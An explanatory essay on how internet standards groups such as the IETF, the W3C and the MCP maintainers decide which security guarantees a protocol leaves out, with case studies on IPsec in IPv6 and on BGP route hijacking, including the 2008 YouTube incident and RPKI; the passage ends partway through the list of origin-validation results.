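# How protocol and standards communities decide which safety guarantees to leave out

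## How a standards group sets a protocol's scope

A communication protocol is a set of rules that lets computers built by different people exchange messages. The rules set the form of messages, the order they may come in and what a computer does when it receives one. Web browsers and servers communicate using HTTP, for example, and the networks that make up the internet use BGP to share which addresses they can reach. Engineers write the rules down in a specification, which becomes a standard when a recognised group adopts it as the common reference.

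The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that carry data across the internet and publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs, or "requests for comments". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers. Other protocols begin inside a single company, which publishes a specification and later invites outsiders to help run the protocol. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, did this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to outside tools. An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions.

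Each of these groups has to set its protocol's scope, meaning what the group agrees to work on. This includes choosing which dangers the protocol will protect its users against, since no protocol covers them all.

### What a specification can promise

A guarantee is a property that the writers of a specification promise will hold as long as the parties follow it. For example, they may promise that a message arrives unaltered or that only the intended recipient can read it. The condition matters because IETF standards are voluntary. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do a thing, for people who choose to do it, and disclaims any attempt to mandate its use or police it. A company may ignore an IETF standard, and the IETF does not inspect the products of companies that say they follow one.

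IETF writers use capitalised keywords, which Scott Bradner defined in RFC 2119 in 1997, to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that someone building a product from the specification may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional. Writers can also make a feature mandatory to implement, which means every conforming product must include it but users may leave it switched off. A group can therefore require every product to support encryption while most traffic still travels unencrypted.

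A protocol cannot make some guarantees because it governs only the messages between the parties. Encryption protects a message in transit, but it cannot protect a recipient whose laptop a thief has already opened. Careful writers state what they assume an attacker can and cannot do, and these assumptions are called the threat model. Even within the threat model, every guarantee requires more computing time, messages, and code, and months of argument before the group agrees on a design.

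A guarantee can be missing from a specification in four ways:

- It can be an explicit non-goal, which the writers state they will not attempt. The designers of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of names, wrote that it would not keep lookups private.
- It can be optional. The HTTP/2 specification allows a browser and a server to communicate with or without encryption.
- The writers can delegate it to another layer of software or another group. The Internet Protocol carries packets without promising that they arrive, and leaves recovery to software on the computers at either end.
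- The writers can simply not mention it. The first BGP specification, from 1989, contains no rule for checking that a network really holds the addresses it announces.

When a specification lists a protection as a non-goal, implementers know to look for it elsewhere. If the specification doesn't mention the protection, they get no such warning, and later readers cannot tell whether the writers considered the danger.

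### Who decides

The IETF has no formal membership. Under *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Bradner, 1998), anyone may join its mailing lists and meetings, and people take part as individuals rather than as delegates of their employers. These rules were still in force in July 2026, when the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page listed their replacement as a draft.

Working groups do most of the writing, and each one exists for a limited task. An Area Director supervises the groups in one field, such as security. The Area Directors and the IETF chair form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves new working groups and finished standards. Someone who wants a new group often begins with a BoF ("birds of a feather"), a session at an IETF meeting held to find out whether enough people care about the subject and will do the work. An Area Director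 has to approve the session. A subject normally gets one session, or at most two in exceptional cases.

The prospective chair and the Area Director then negotiate a charter, which sets what the group may and may not do. Bradner calls it a contract between the group and the IETF. The charter should cover the work's expected effect on security, as well as matters such as architecture, operations and scaling. Before approving a group, the Area Director and the IESG also ask whether interest in it extends beyond a single vendor, and whether its backers merely want the IETF to "bless" technology developed elsewhere. The public has at least a week to comment, and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a senior oversight body, gives advice. The IESG then approves the charter, asks for changes or rejects it.

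Once a charter is approved, a chair may reject any contribution that falls outside it. If a participant proposes a protection they believe is necessary, the chair can therefore reject it as out of scope before anyone has discussed the protection itself. Changing the scope requires a new charter, which needs the same approvals as the old one.

Within its charter, a group decides by rough consensus. Bradner wrote that 51% is not enough and that 99% is better than rough, and left the judgement in between to the chair. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, rejected counting heads and asked instead whether the group has considered and answered each objection. If it has, it may go ahead even if the objector remains unconvinced, so a hundred people in favour and five against might fall short of rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against might reach it. In slides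 for a meeting in Montréal, the editors revising Bradner's rules dropped the percentages and pointed to Resnick's document instead (IETF, 2025).

A person who thinks a working group has made a serious technical mistake can take the matter to the chair, then the Area Director, the IESG and finally the IAB. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft update of the rules, restates this sequence. The IESG (2025) confirmed that people may appeal any action by a chair, an Area Director or the IESG itself. According to the IAB's *Appeals* page, the board can annul an IESG decision but cannot make a new one in the IESG's place. Someone who objects to a standard because it lacks a guarantee may therefore get the standard's approval annulled, but must still persuade a working group to write the guarantee.

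The W3C, by contrast, has member organisations, each with one representative on an Advisory Committee. Its staff, known as the Team, draft charters with the members, who then review them (W3C, 2023). The Director, for decades the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, had the formal power to open these reviews. W3C (2023) proposed transferring that power to the Team, which had long exercised it in practice.

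Outsiders can comment on most draft charters in public. Since August 2025, drafters have had to address those comments before the members' review begins, during a stage called Charter Refinement (W3C, 2025). The W3C Team decides when to open this stage. According to PPC Land's trade press report *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*, the Team can turn down a request from members' representatives if it finds a proposal immature or outside the W3C's mission.

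W3C hoped that the new stage would reduce the number of formal objections. A member or participant can put a formal objection on record, and W3C must then rule on it before the charter or standard can advance. If discussion doesn't settle the objection, a panel called the W3C Council decides, which W3C describes as rare. According to W3C's list of rulings, one Council upheld an objection to declaring obsolete a web feature that makes phones vibrate, and another overruled the remaining objections to a statement of privacy principles. Advisory Committee representatives can also vote on appeals.

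Anyone may propose a change to MCP by submitting a Specification Enhancement Proposal, a procedure that the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in July 2025 with its first formal governance rules. Three levels of named individuals make the decisions. Maintainers look after components. Core Maintainers steer the specification, vote on proposals every two weeks and can veto maintainers' decisions by majority vote. The two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove Core Maintainers. The governance rules give them the customary open-source title of "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Only they can propose an amendment to those rules, which then needs the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the consent of LF Projects, the legal entity that houses the project.

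The rules reserve no seats for companies, and maintainers who change jobs keep their role. Employers can still have influence through the maintainers who work for them. For example, Den Delimarsky, whom the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced as a Lead Maintainer in April, works at Anthropic.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also decide scope one proposal at a time. An MCP charter template for working groups lets group leads close a proposal that does not fit the roadmap if they record their reasons, and the proposer may appeal to the Core Maintainers. MCP's *Contributor Ladder* makes "long-term restraint in protocol evolution" one of the Core Maintainers' duties, so anyone who proposes a new guarantee starts with a presumption against them. But two people who want a guarantee have far fewer bodies to persuade than they would at the IETF, so much depends on their views.

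### Reasons to leave a guarantee out

Sometimes the protocol is the wrong place for a guarantee. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) named this idea and gave it its standard form in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that some functions need the knowledge and help of the applications at the two ends of a connection, so the network between them cannot provide those functions completely, although a partial version may be worth having for speed.

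"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses as its main example a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and sends it over the network in packets, and B reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk. A faulty disk, a bug in the copying software, a brief memory error, a lost or altered packet, or a crash halfway through can damage the file. A network that guarantees perfect delivery prevents only the packet errors. A careful program therefore stores a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, with the file. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from the disk, recomputes the number and sends it to A, and if the numbers differ, the program starts again. Once the program does this, a more reliable network only reduces how often it has to retry.

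A network at MIT checked each packet on every link between its gateways, the machines that join one local network to another, and programmers there assumed that this made transmission reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

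Saltzer and colleagues still thought some reliability within the network was well worth providing, as a way to improve performance. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of *n* messages arrives whole with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for a hundred messages and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. They also warned that the right choice depends on what the endpoints are. In a live telephone call, delaying the sound to resend a damaged packet does more harm than leaving a short gap, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat. Someone playing back a recorded message cannot ask, so accuracy matters more than delay.

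"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" applies its reasoning to encryption. If the network encrypts, users must trust it with the keys, the data is exposed between the network and the receiving application, and the application still has to check that the message is authentic. The paper does give network encryption a separate use, which is to stop a misbehaving program from sending out readable secrets.

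The end-to-end argument against a low-level guarantee is strong where the endpoints can do the whole job and know that they have to. The MIT programmers could have checked their files but did not, because they thought somebody else had. The endpoints also cannot do everything. Two computers can encrypt their messages to each other, but they cannot make the machines in between carry those messages to the right place.

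Another reason to leave out a guarantee is to help a protocol spread. RFC 5218, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (IAB, 2008), by Dave Thaler and Bernard Aboba, examines case histories including HTTP and the early Wi-Fi encryption scheme WEP. It concludes that the most important factors in a protocol's initial success are meeting a real need and being deployable gradually, with some benefit to early adopters before everyone else has joined. Security and good design did not seem to matter much at that stage. They mattered more for what the RFC calls wild success, when a protocol far outgrows its original purpose or scale and becomes a more attractive target. On this evidence, a group that insists at launch on a guarantee that is hard to deploy risks producing a secure protocol that nobody uses. However, the RFC draws on only a few case histories, and these cannot show how a protocol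 would have fared with the guarantee included.

The last common reason for leaving something out is that another group is responsible for it. Alvestrand wrote that the IETF should not take the lead where it lacks the competence to write sound standards, and that it does not try to control protocols for which it is not responsible. Salz and Bradner's draft adds that a working group may build on an outside specification only if the original developer hands over control of changes. Such rules keep two groups from publishing rival versions of the same protocol. They work less well when a guarantee depends on two protocols, because each group can reasonably regard it as the other's responsibility. Alvestrand also wrote that when the IETF takes ownership of a protocol, it accepts responsibility for all aspects of it.

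### The cost of adding it later

The main argument against leaving out a guarantee is that it becomes hard to add once many products depend on the protocol. Suppose a group adds signatures to a protocol that began without them. Senders gain nothing by signing until receivers check signatures, and the first receivers to check cannot refuse unsigned messages without losing contact with most of the network. As long as receivers accept both kinds, an attacker can send unsigned messages. Early adopters do the work of changing, but most of the benefit comes only when the last products switch.

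At the IETF, a revised standard must go through the full standards process as if it were new, and the IESG may keep the old version as a standard alongside it to serve what Salz and Bradner call the "installed base". Resnick gives a hypothetical example in which a working group prefers the clumsier of two designs because its members already have a lot of similar code and do not want to risk something untested. Under rough consensus, a group can agree that an objection identifies a real shortcoming and still decide that fixing it is not worth the trouble. The same reasoning would let a group leave a known security gap open unless another rule prevents it, and the IETF separately requires strong security in its standards.

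Thaler and Aboba argued that a protocol with security flaws can still succeed widely if it is extensible enough for its designers to correct the flaws in later versions. Much of the disagreement between "launch now and fix it later" and "now or never" is about whether a protocol meets that condition and how quickly users will replace old products. Both are hard to judge at launch, when the group has to choose.

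### Linking an omission to an outcome

After a standards group leaves out a guarantee, users may suffer an attack that would have succeeded even with the guarantee in place. Asking the same three questions about every case helps to distinguish such attacks from harm that the omission caused.

A passage about a missing guarantee in a charter, mailing-list thread or specification shows that people noticed the gap, and it often includes their reasons for leaving it. IETF working groups must keep public archives of their mailing lists, and Bradner advises them to summarise the history of their decisions in the finished documents. MCP's rules require maintainers to record decisions and the discussion behind them on a shared chat server. Without a record, readers can't tell a deliberate choice from an oversight and can only guess at the group's motives.

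*Would the attack work if every party followed the specification?* If the attacker needed a programming error or a vendor who ignored a MUST, the fault lies mainly with the product. Cases that involve a SHOULD are less clear. An implementer can set a SHOULD aside for a good reason and still conform, so when an attack depends on that choice, the group that chose the weaker word is partly responsible.

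*Did anyone add a fix later, and if so, who added it and how long after?* If the original group adds the missing guarantee and the attack stops working, that is good evidence that the omission mattered. If people working on another layer supply the fix, delegating the guarantee to that layer may have been sound, even though the fix came late. The delay gives only a rough idea of how hard it was to add the guarantee afterwards, because a long delay can also mean that few attackers took an interest.

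## The IETF's requirement that standards include strong security

Since 1995 the IETF has limited working groups' freedom to publish protocols with known security gaps. IETF standards must now contain strong security mechanisms, and their authors must say which attacks the protocol does not stop.

### From "not discussed" to MUST

RFC 821, the 1982 standard for sending email, has no section on security because nobody required one at the time. Neither does the first BGP specification. Later, the instructions for RFC authors required a Security Considerations section, but an author could comply with a stock sentence saying that the memo did not discuss security issues. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, cite the 1997 edition of those instructions for the requirement and describe the sections written until then as relatively weak.

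The push for stronger rules began with a dispute about encryption. In the mid-1990s the United States restricted the export of strong cryptography, so vendors sold weakened "export grade" versions abroad. At the IETF's meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995, the IESG asked participants whether standards should support the weak versions. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) reports an overwhelming consensus for the best security available, regardless of national policies. Participants came to call this the Danvers Doctrine.

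The immediate question at Danvers was how strong the security in a standard should be. Schiller acknowledges that the IETF extended the answer over the following years, until people took it to mean that every IETF protocol should operate securely. Schiller's RFC 3365 made that broader reading formal policy in 2002.

### Volunteers and charters

In March 1997, the IAB brought 24 engineers to Bell Labs in New Jersey for three days to work on a security architecture for the internet. They agreed that security was not optional and that designers had to build it in from the beginning. *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* (Bellovin, 1998) says that attacks were increasing, ready-made attack scripts were in circulation, and attackers were turning from random university machines to routers and name servers. Most of the 24 used cryptography to connect to their home networks from the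 meeting room, but few other people on the internet encrypted anything, even when they should have.

The participants also saw that the IETF, as a volunteer organisation, was badly placed to act on their advice. Bellovin asked who would do the security work. Protocol designers often lack the time, interest and training. Security specialists may be busy or not care about the protocol, and "we cannot order them to serve".

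Bellovin wrote that whatever management the IETF has lies in its working group charters. Like Bradner, Bellovin treated charters as contracts. Bellovin asked whether the IESG can impose a new requirement on a group that already has a charter, and what should happen if security would mean rebuilding a protocol that the group has reworked for several years, but answered neither question. The IESG can block an insecure protocol by refusing to approve it, but it still needs somebody willing to design a secure one.

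The workshop's remedy was to put the duty into charters from the start. Bellovin suggested a short clause committing each group to analyse its protocols for possible breaches, remove the threats it could, and document and guard against the rest. For every threat, authors would then state one of four things:

- The protocol itself reduces the threat.
- An outside mechanism reduces it.
- The threat is irrelevant to this protocol.
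- The protocol does not address the threat, so nobody should use it where that attack is possible.

Bellovin also warned that IPsec, a set of protocols that encrypts and authenticates packets travelling between two machines, could not solve the security problem for everyone, though many people expected it to. IPsec was hard to deploy on individual computers, did not protect an email once a server had stored it for forwarding, did not determine who was allowed to do what, and could not stop an attacker from exhausting a machine's resources. The participants still named IPsec as a core mechanism. They listed secure routing and secure email among the missing pieces, and noted that two IETF standards for secure email had not been widely adopted, while PGP, which was developed outside the standards process, had become the de facto standard.

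Atkinson (1997) drafted the promised advice to authors, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, in July of that year. The draft expired, and the IETF did not publish finished guidelines until 2003.

### Why closed networks get no exemption

Schiller's 2002 policy requires IETF standard protocols to use appropriate strong security mechanisms. Working groups had often resisted, arguing that their protocol was meant only for a protected environment, such as a company network with no connection to the internet. Schiller replied that nobody can predict where people will use a protocol. Applications built on the internet's basic protocols tend to end up on the open internet even when their designers never intended it, and by the time anyone notices, it is too late to add security.

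Schiller's argument depends on how often protocols spread beyond the networks they were designed for, but he gives no examples or counts. Rescorla and Korver later added two reasons for strong security that apply even to protocols that don't spread. A network that looks isolated may not be, because someone has reconfigured it or its firewall lets through web traffic that carries other protocols inside it. And some of the most serious attackers are insiders, who are already behind the firewall.

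The policy follows Schiller's distinction between "MUST implement" and "MUST use". Products must include the security mechanism, but whoever deploys them may disable it, because security processing can slow a system down and may bring no benefit on a network that is safe for other reasons. Schiller counts a whole enterprise as an "end user", so an employer can make the choice for its staff.

Strong security also doesn't always require secrecy. Schiller gives the example of a building whose heating vents take commands over a network. The commands can be public, but each vent must be able to check that they are genuine and unaltered, or an intruder could change the temperature. Whether a protocol must provide confidentiality therefore depends on the application. Schiller admitted that even mentioning cryptography in many IETF meetings "causes eyes to glaze over", but a protocol will probably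 need some of it whether or not it provides confidentiality.

### What authors must write about attacks

Rescorla and Korver's guidelines, published as RFC 3552 in 2003, cover the written side of the requirement. Authors must name the attacks that are out of scope and explain why. For attacks in scope, they must separate the ones the protocol protects against from the ones it remains susceptible to. They have to consider at least these:

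- eavesdropping
- replay, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again
- insertion, deletion and modification of messages
- a man in the middle, who sits between two parties and impersonates each to the other

They must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users, and describe the risk that remains after the defences are in place.

Under the IETF's rules, an author who relies on a lower layer for security must specify which protections that layer has to supply, and cannot just tell people to run the protocol over IPsec. The analysis must also cover use across the global internet with no firewalls, even if only to justify leaving that case out. Rescorla and Korver add that the IESG will generally refuse a standards-track protocol that lacks strong authentication, either built in or through a tight binding to a lower layer.

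Apart from that requirement, the guidelines leave groups a good deal of freedom. A protocol doesn't have to resist every attack, and a group may leave out a guarantee if it acknowledges the gap and explains why. The main effect is that groups list omissions they might otherwise not mention as explicit non-goals, with reasons that a reviewer can dispute.

In 2003, two decades after RFC 821, Rescorla and Korver applied their rules to email as an example of a good security section. By then the email standard had been updated to acknowledge that even fairly casual users could forge mail well enough to trick a naive recipient. Rescorla and Korver added a passage on spam, explaining that a receiving mail server cannot realistically turn away senders who do not authenticate themselves. The vast majority of senders did not, so refusing them would have broken email, and the weakness could be described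 but not removed.

### The assumption that endpoints are uncompromised

In the guidelines' threat model, Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network, and can read any packet, remove or change it without detection, and inject forgeries. They also assume that the computers at the two ends have not been compromised. Protecting against a compromised endpoint is "extraordinarily difficult", they wrote, although a protocol can limit the damage. They asked for more care where breaking into a single system would undo the security of many others, as with a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites.

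Critics challenged the endpoint assumption as encryption spread and the network itself became harder to attack. Farrell (2019) warned that ignoring the problem would widen the gap between how designers expected protocols to be deployed and how people deployed them, but doubted that the IETF would reach rough consensus on a wider threat model. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, argued that the party at the other end may be compromised or malicious, or may have interests that differ from the user's.

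Arkko and Farrell's smallest proposed change was to make "end-systems" singular. The 2003 text assumes that the "end-systems" in an exchange are uncompromised. Arkko and Farrell would assume this only of the "end-system" running the protocol, and would have designers limit the harm done when the other parties are compromised or act against its interests. Designers would then have to consider what the other side could do with each piece of information it receives. The draft also collects measures already in use, several of them in a passage that Rescorla helped to write. With forward security, for example, the endpoints delete their temporary keys after use, so someone who later steals a long-term key cannot read earlier messages. Certificate Transparency pushes certificate authorities to publish the certificates they issue, so outsiders can spot improper ones.

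Rescorla defended the original model in a January 2020 mailing-list thread, writing that the 2003 document had recorded an existing consensus and that a protocol for securing communications cannot do much if you don't trust the endpoints. Rescorla also argued that mass surveillance, which the IETF had classed as an attack in RFC 7258 in 2014, did not require a new model, because the old one already assumed an attacker who could observe everything. But Rescorla thought the text neglected the web, where a browser runs many untrusted programs on one machine and has to protect them from each other. In a reply, *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution*, Aboba (2020) agreed that the document felt dated and found the word "endpoint" too general. Designers may need to state which parts of a device, such as the browser, the web page's own code or a secure chip, they trust with which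 data.

Rescorla is right that encryption cannot stop a recipient from leaking what it has decrypted. Arkko and Farrell are partly addressing a different question by asking how much the protocol should send to that recipient, which a designer can influence. Their wording would also have made more attacks reportable, because the 2003 text lets an author exclude misbehaviour by the other party from the threat model by citing the general assumption.

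Brian Carpenter, who had attended the 1997 workshop, wrote in the thread that a debate about abstract models should not obscure the purpose of the guidelines, which was to get rid of the "not discussed" sentence.

Drafts revising the guidelines repeatedly expired. Nir and Westerlund (2016) drafted a new version under the old title, which expired in February 2017. McFadden and Mills (2020), in *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections*, wanted to study published sections before anyone rewrote the guidelines, and reported an experiment on sixteen years of them. Their draft expired in March 2021. Arkko and Farrell last revised their own draft in February 2021, and it expired that August.

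The IAB had meanwhile set up a programme on the subject, which could discuss threats and publish documents. In *Some possible BCP 72 additions*, Arkko told the IETF's security specialists that the programme was not responsible for changing IETF policy, and that nobody meant to weaken the protection that encryption already gave. The IAB closed the programme in September 2022, saying that the topic was still important, and left any change to the security policy to the IETF (IAB, 2022).

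Narrower changes did succeed. The RFC Editor's record lists two updates to the 2003 guidelines, along with a small correction that Carpenter (2025) submitted in *RFC Errata* in October 2025. RFC 8996 withdrew old versions of the encryption protocol TLS, and RFC 9416 added advice on the numbers that protocols use to label packets and connections, which attackers can exploit if they guess them. According to the IETF write-up, an Area Director sponsored RFC 9416 because the work was too small to justify a working group. The broader revisions did not advance by a similar route, and the endpoint assumption remains as Rescorla and Korver wrote it.

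The shortage of expertise that the 1997 workshop described also persists. In March 2026 Joe Clarke commented on a draft that asks protocol designers to consider how a new protocol might help attackers. In a message to Michael (2026), one of the draft's authors, Clarke said he liked the idea but worried that threat modelling is not a common skill.

### A test of the rule: IPsec in IPv6

For many years, the IETF's list of requirements for devices using IPv6, the version of the Internet Protocol designed to replace IPv4, stated that every device MUST support IPsec. But two machines need shared secret keys before IPsec can protect anything, and the 2006 version of the list required only that an administrator be able to enter keys by hand. Automatic key exchange, through a protocol called IKE, was recommended (a SHOULD). A device could therefore conform fully and still have no practical way to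 set up a protected connection with an unfamiliar machine.

In July 2010 Thomas Narten proposed lowering IPsec from a MUST to a SHOULD as well. Narten argued that the MUST "rings hollow" without key management, and the group had always hesitated to require IKE, the key management protocol, because small devices struggled with it. Other tools, such as TLS and SSH, suited many applications better, and the MUST had not made all vendors implement IPsec. Brian (2010) agreed, adding that government and corporate buyers could still require IPsec in their purchasing rules without burdening every cheap device.

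A participant who signed as Tony made the best case for keeping the MUST. Tony argued that without one mandatory mechanism, two products picked at random may have no secure way to communicate, and nobody knows which devices will need to communicate securely in six months. Tony also predicted that application designers would go back to inventing "47 flavors" of security that few people understood or configured correctly, and that vendors would never implement a SHOULD. JMC (2010) had been willing to make IKE a SHOULD, but asked for a MUST on both IPsec and IKE after seeing implementers treat SHOULD as MAY.

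Tony's argument supports JMC's version of the rule better than the IETF's. A common encryption format doesn't help two unfamiliar devices if neither can obtain a key for the other. To achieve what Tony wanted, the rule would have had to require every sensor and phone to support automatic key exchange and some way to check the other device's identity. The group had been unwilling to go that far.

After discussions at the IETF's 2010 meeting in Maastricht, Narten reported support for making IPsec a recommendation (SHOULD), and Sheila (2010) replied approvingly. Jankiewicz and colleagues (2011) made this change in *IPv6 Node Requirements*, on the grounds that no one technology suits every need and that some devices have very limited hardware or run only one or two applications. The IETF kept that wording in a draft update of July 2026. The change did not conflict with Schiller's policy, which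 requires each protocol to have appropriate strong security but does not require IPsec.

The evidence on what the MUST achieved comes from practitioners' recollections. In December 2011, members of a mailing list run by RIPE, a European network operators' forum, were discussing which features to require in IPv6 equipment. Fernando Gont described the old requirement as mostly "words on paper", and merike (2011) agreed that many IPv6 devices had lacked IPsec for years. merike also recalled an earlier comment that MUST or SHOULD would make little difference to whether vendors wrote the code. The people drafting the equipment list still wanted to keep IPsec mandatory for everything except low-power devices, much as Brian had suggested buyers could.

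Beckman (2015) remembered it differently, asserting that plenty of products had included IPsec before 2011 and that the vast majority of IPv6 devices on the internet had it by 2015. Both accounts could be true if ordinary computers had IPsec and many specialised devices did not. But Beckman's account does not show that the MUST was responsible, because vendors may have added IPsec for other reasons, such as demand from companies that used it to link their offices. A product can also include IPsec without anyone switching it on, and none of these writers gave a figure for how often people did.

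## Internet routing: BGP without proof of who holds an address

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run separately by internet providers, companies, universities and governments. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) lets these networks share which addresses each can reach. Each network is called an autonomous system and has an identifying number. In 2008, YouTube's was 36561 and Pakistan Telecom's was 17557.

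### How a route spreads

*A Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)* (Lougheed and Rekhter, 1989) sets out the basic procedure that networks still follow. Routers in two neighbouring networks open a connection, send each other their full routing tables, and then send updates when something changes. An update lists addresses and the path to them, given as the numbers of the networks that traffic has to cross. The receiving router checks that the message is well formed and that no network appears in the path twice, since that would send traffic in circles. If the new route is better than its current one, the router adopts it, adds its own network's number to the path and passes the update to other neighbours.

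All of these checks concern the form of the message. If a network announces somebody else's addresses in a well-formed update with no loops, its neighbour accepts the route and passes it on, and the next network does the same, though only the first network has done anything wrong.

BGP-4, the version in use today, lets networks announce blocks of different sizes. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and the "/22" in 208.65.152.0/22 means that all addresses in the block share their first 22 bits. The other ten bits can vary, so the block contains 1,024 addresses. A /24 contains 256 and a /25 contains 128. When a router has routes for two blocks that both contain an address, it uses the route for the narrower block, even if the path is longer. This rule lets a company take a few addresses out of its provider's block and connect them somewhere else. It also lets anyone who announces a narrower block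 than the real holder does attract that block's traffic wherever routers accept the announcement.

### Security in the BGP specifications

Lougheed and Rekhter's document has no security section, but it does have an optional field for authentication data, in which a code of zero, the default, meant no authentication. The field could help a router confirm which neighbour had connected to it, but not whether that neighbour's routes were true. Rekhter and Li's *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (1995) has a one-sentence security section on its last page: "Security issues are not discussed in this document."

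The IETF published a full analysis in 2006. Murphy (2006), in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, identified three missing protections:

- BGP has no strong mechanism of its own to show that a message between two neighbours is unaltered, recent and from the neighbour it appears to come from.
- It has no mechanism to check that a network has the authority to announce a block of addresses.
- It has no mechanism to check that the path in an announcement, and the other details attached to it, are authentic.

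By then the IETF required strong security in its standards, and the revised BGP specification of the same month made one mechanism mandatory to implement. The operators of two neighbouring routers agree on a secret, which each router uses to compute a code that the other can check. If the operators switch it on, this protects the connection against outsiders who forge or alter messages, but not against a neighbour that sends false routes. Murphy noted that legitimate neighbours have the knowledge to make bogus routes believable, and that faulty and misconfigured routers had already caused widespread disruption.

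### The case for the original designers

Murphy explains the gaps by noting that BGP dates from before the internet became "contentious". The protocol's early history supports this. Lougheed and Rekhter published BGP as an experimental protocol, with working versions for Cisco's routers and for NSFNET, the US research backbone. There were few networks, and the people who ran them mostly knew each other, so an operator who saw a wrong route could call the person responsible.

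BGP's designers also lacked the tools to make networks prove which addresses they held. Such proof requires somebody to certify who holds what, and most of the regional registries that do this today did not exist in 1989. A patent restricted the use of RSA, the leading signature method, in the United States until 2000. The 1989 protocol also limited messages to 1,024 bytes, which left little room for a chain of signatures.

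However, the danger was already known. Bellovin, who later wrote the report on the IAB's security workshop, had described attacks on routing protocols in a paper that appeared two months before the first BGP specification. The defence is also weaker for 1995, when commercial providers were taking over from the research backbone. The earliest repair on Murphy's list dates from 1996, so Rekhter and Li had no ready-made cryptographic design to adopt, which explains why the protocol had no protection. But they could still have warned operators that a neighbour can announce anything and that they should therefore check what their customers send.

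### How Pakistan Telecom took YouTube offline

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. According to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), the obvious way to do this is to filter traffic to the site's addresses. Pakistan Telecom instead created its own destination for those addresses, so that its customers' requests would never leave its network.

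YouTube was announcing the address block 208.65.152.0/22. According to *YouTube Hijacked* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008), its web servers were all in one quarter of that block, 208.65.153.0/24, along with the name servers that browsers need to find the site. On 24 February, Pakistan Telecom announced this /24 to its international provider, PCCW Global. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* faults PCCW Global for not checking the announcement. *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by the European address registry RIPE NCC, uses the updates the registry's collectors received to reconstruct what followed.

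| Time (UTC) | Announcement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24, and PCCW passes it on | Routers around the world send YouTube's traffic to Pakistan |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | Routers choose between two equal blocks by other rules, such as the shorter path, and some still choose Pakistan Telecom |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two /25 halves | Routers that receive these send the traffic to YouTube |
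| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's number appears twice in its path | More routers prefer YouTube's shorter path |
| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws Pakistan Telecom's routes | The hijack ends |

The false route reached its widest extent within two minutes, but YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. Its best countermeasure, announcing /25 routes, worked only in part because many operators discard blocks narrower than a /24. The /25 routes reached 21 of the networks that feed RIPE NCC's collectors, compared with 105 for the /24. RIPE NCC also cautioned that its data cannot show how many users lost access.

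The authentication that the 2006 specification required would not have helped, because PCCW knew that the announcement came from Pakistan Telecom and nobody had altered it on the way. The problem was that Pakistan Telecom had no right to the addresses it announced. The route could spread only because the protocol let routers accept and repeat it without proof of who held the addresses, and because PCCW did not check. An operator can list the address blocks that each customer holds and reject announcements for any others, and RIPE NCC pointed out that this kind of configuration stops such announcements from spreading. Murphy had written two years earlier that filtering worked near some customer connections but not near the centre of the internet, where a carrier receives too many routes from too many networks to check them against a list.

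Pakistan Telecom was trying to censor a website at home, but thieves have used the same weakness. In April 2018 a small provider in Ohio announced narrower blocks of Amazon's addresses than Amazon itself announced. Those blocks contained name servers for the cryptocurrency wallet MyEtherWallet. For about two hours, some people who looked up the site reached a copy run by the thieves, who took about $150,000 in ether. The copy had no valid certificate, so victims had to click through a browser warning to use it.

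### Signed address records

Stephen Kent and two colleagues published S-BGP, the best-known early fix, in 2000. Under S-BGP, the holder of an address block signs a statement naming the network that may announce it, and each network on the path adds its own signature before passing a route on. In 2006, Murphy described S-BGP and competing designs as "still controversial" and not in common use.

The IETF took up the problem in its Secure Inter-Domain Routing (SIDR) working group. The group's charter, as *Threat Model for BGP Path Security* (Kent and Chi, 2014) describes it, called for protecting only what a router needs to verify that a route passed through the networks in its path and that the address block is the one originally announced. Any solution also had to build on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a shared system of certificates that the IETF published as RFC 6480 in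 2012.

RPKI follows the way organisations receive addresses. A registry that allocates a block to a provider also issues a certificate for it, and the provider can use the certificate to sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). This record contains the block, the number of the network that may announce it, and the narrowest block that network may announce. RFC 6811, published in 2013, defines how a router uses the records. This check, called origin validation, has three possible results:

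- The route is valid if a record covers its block and matches both the size of the block and the origin, meaning the network at the start of the path.
- It is invalid if one or more records cover the block but none matches.
- It is "not found" if no record covers the block.

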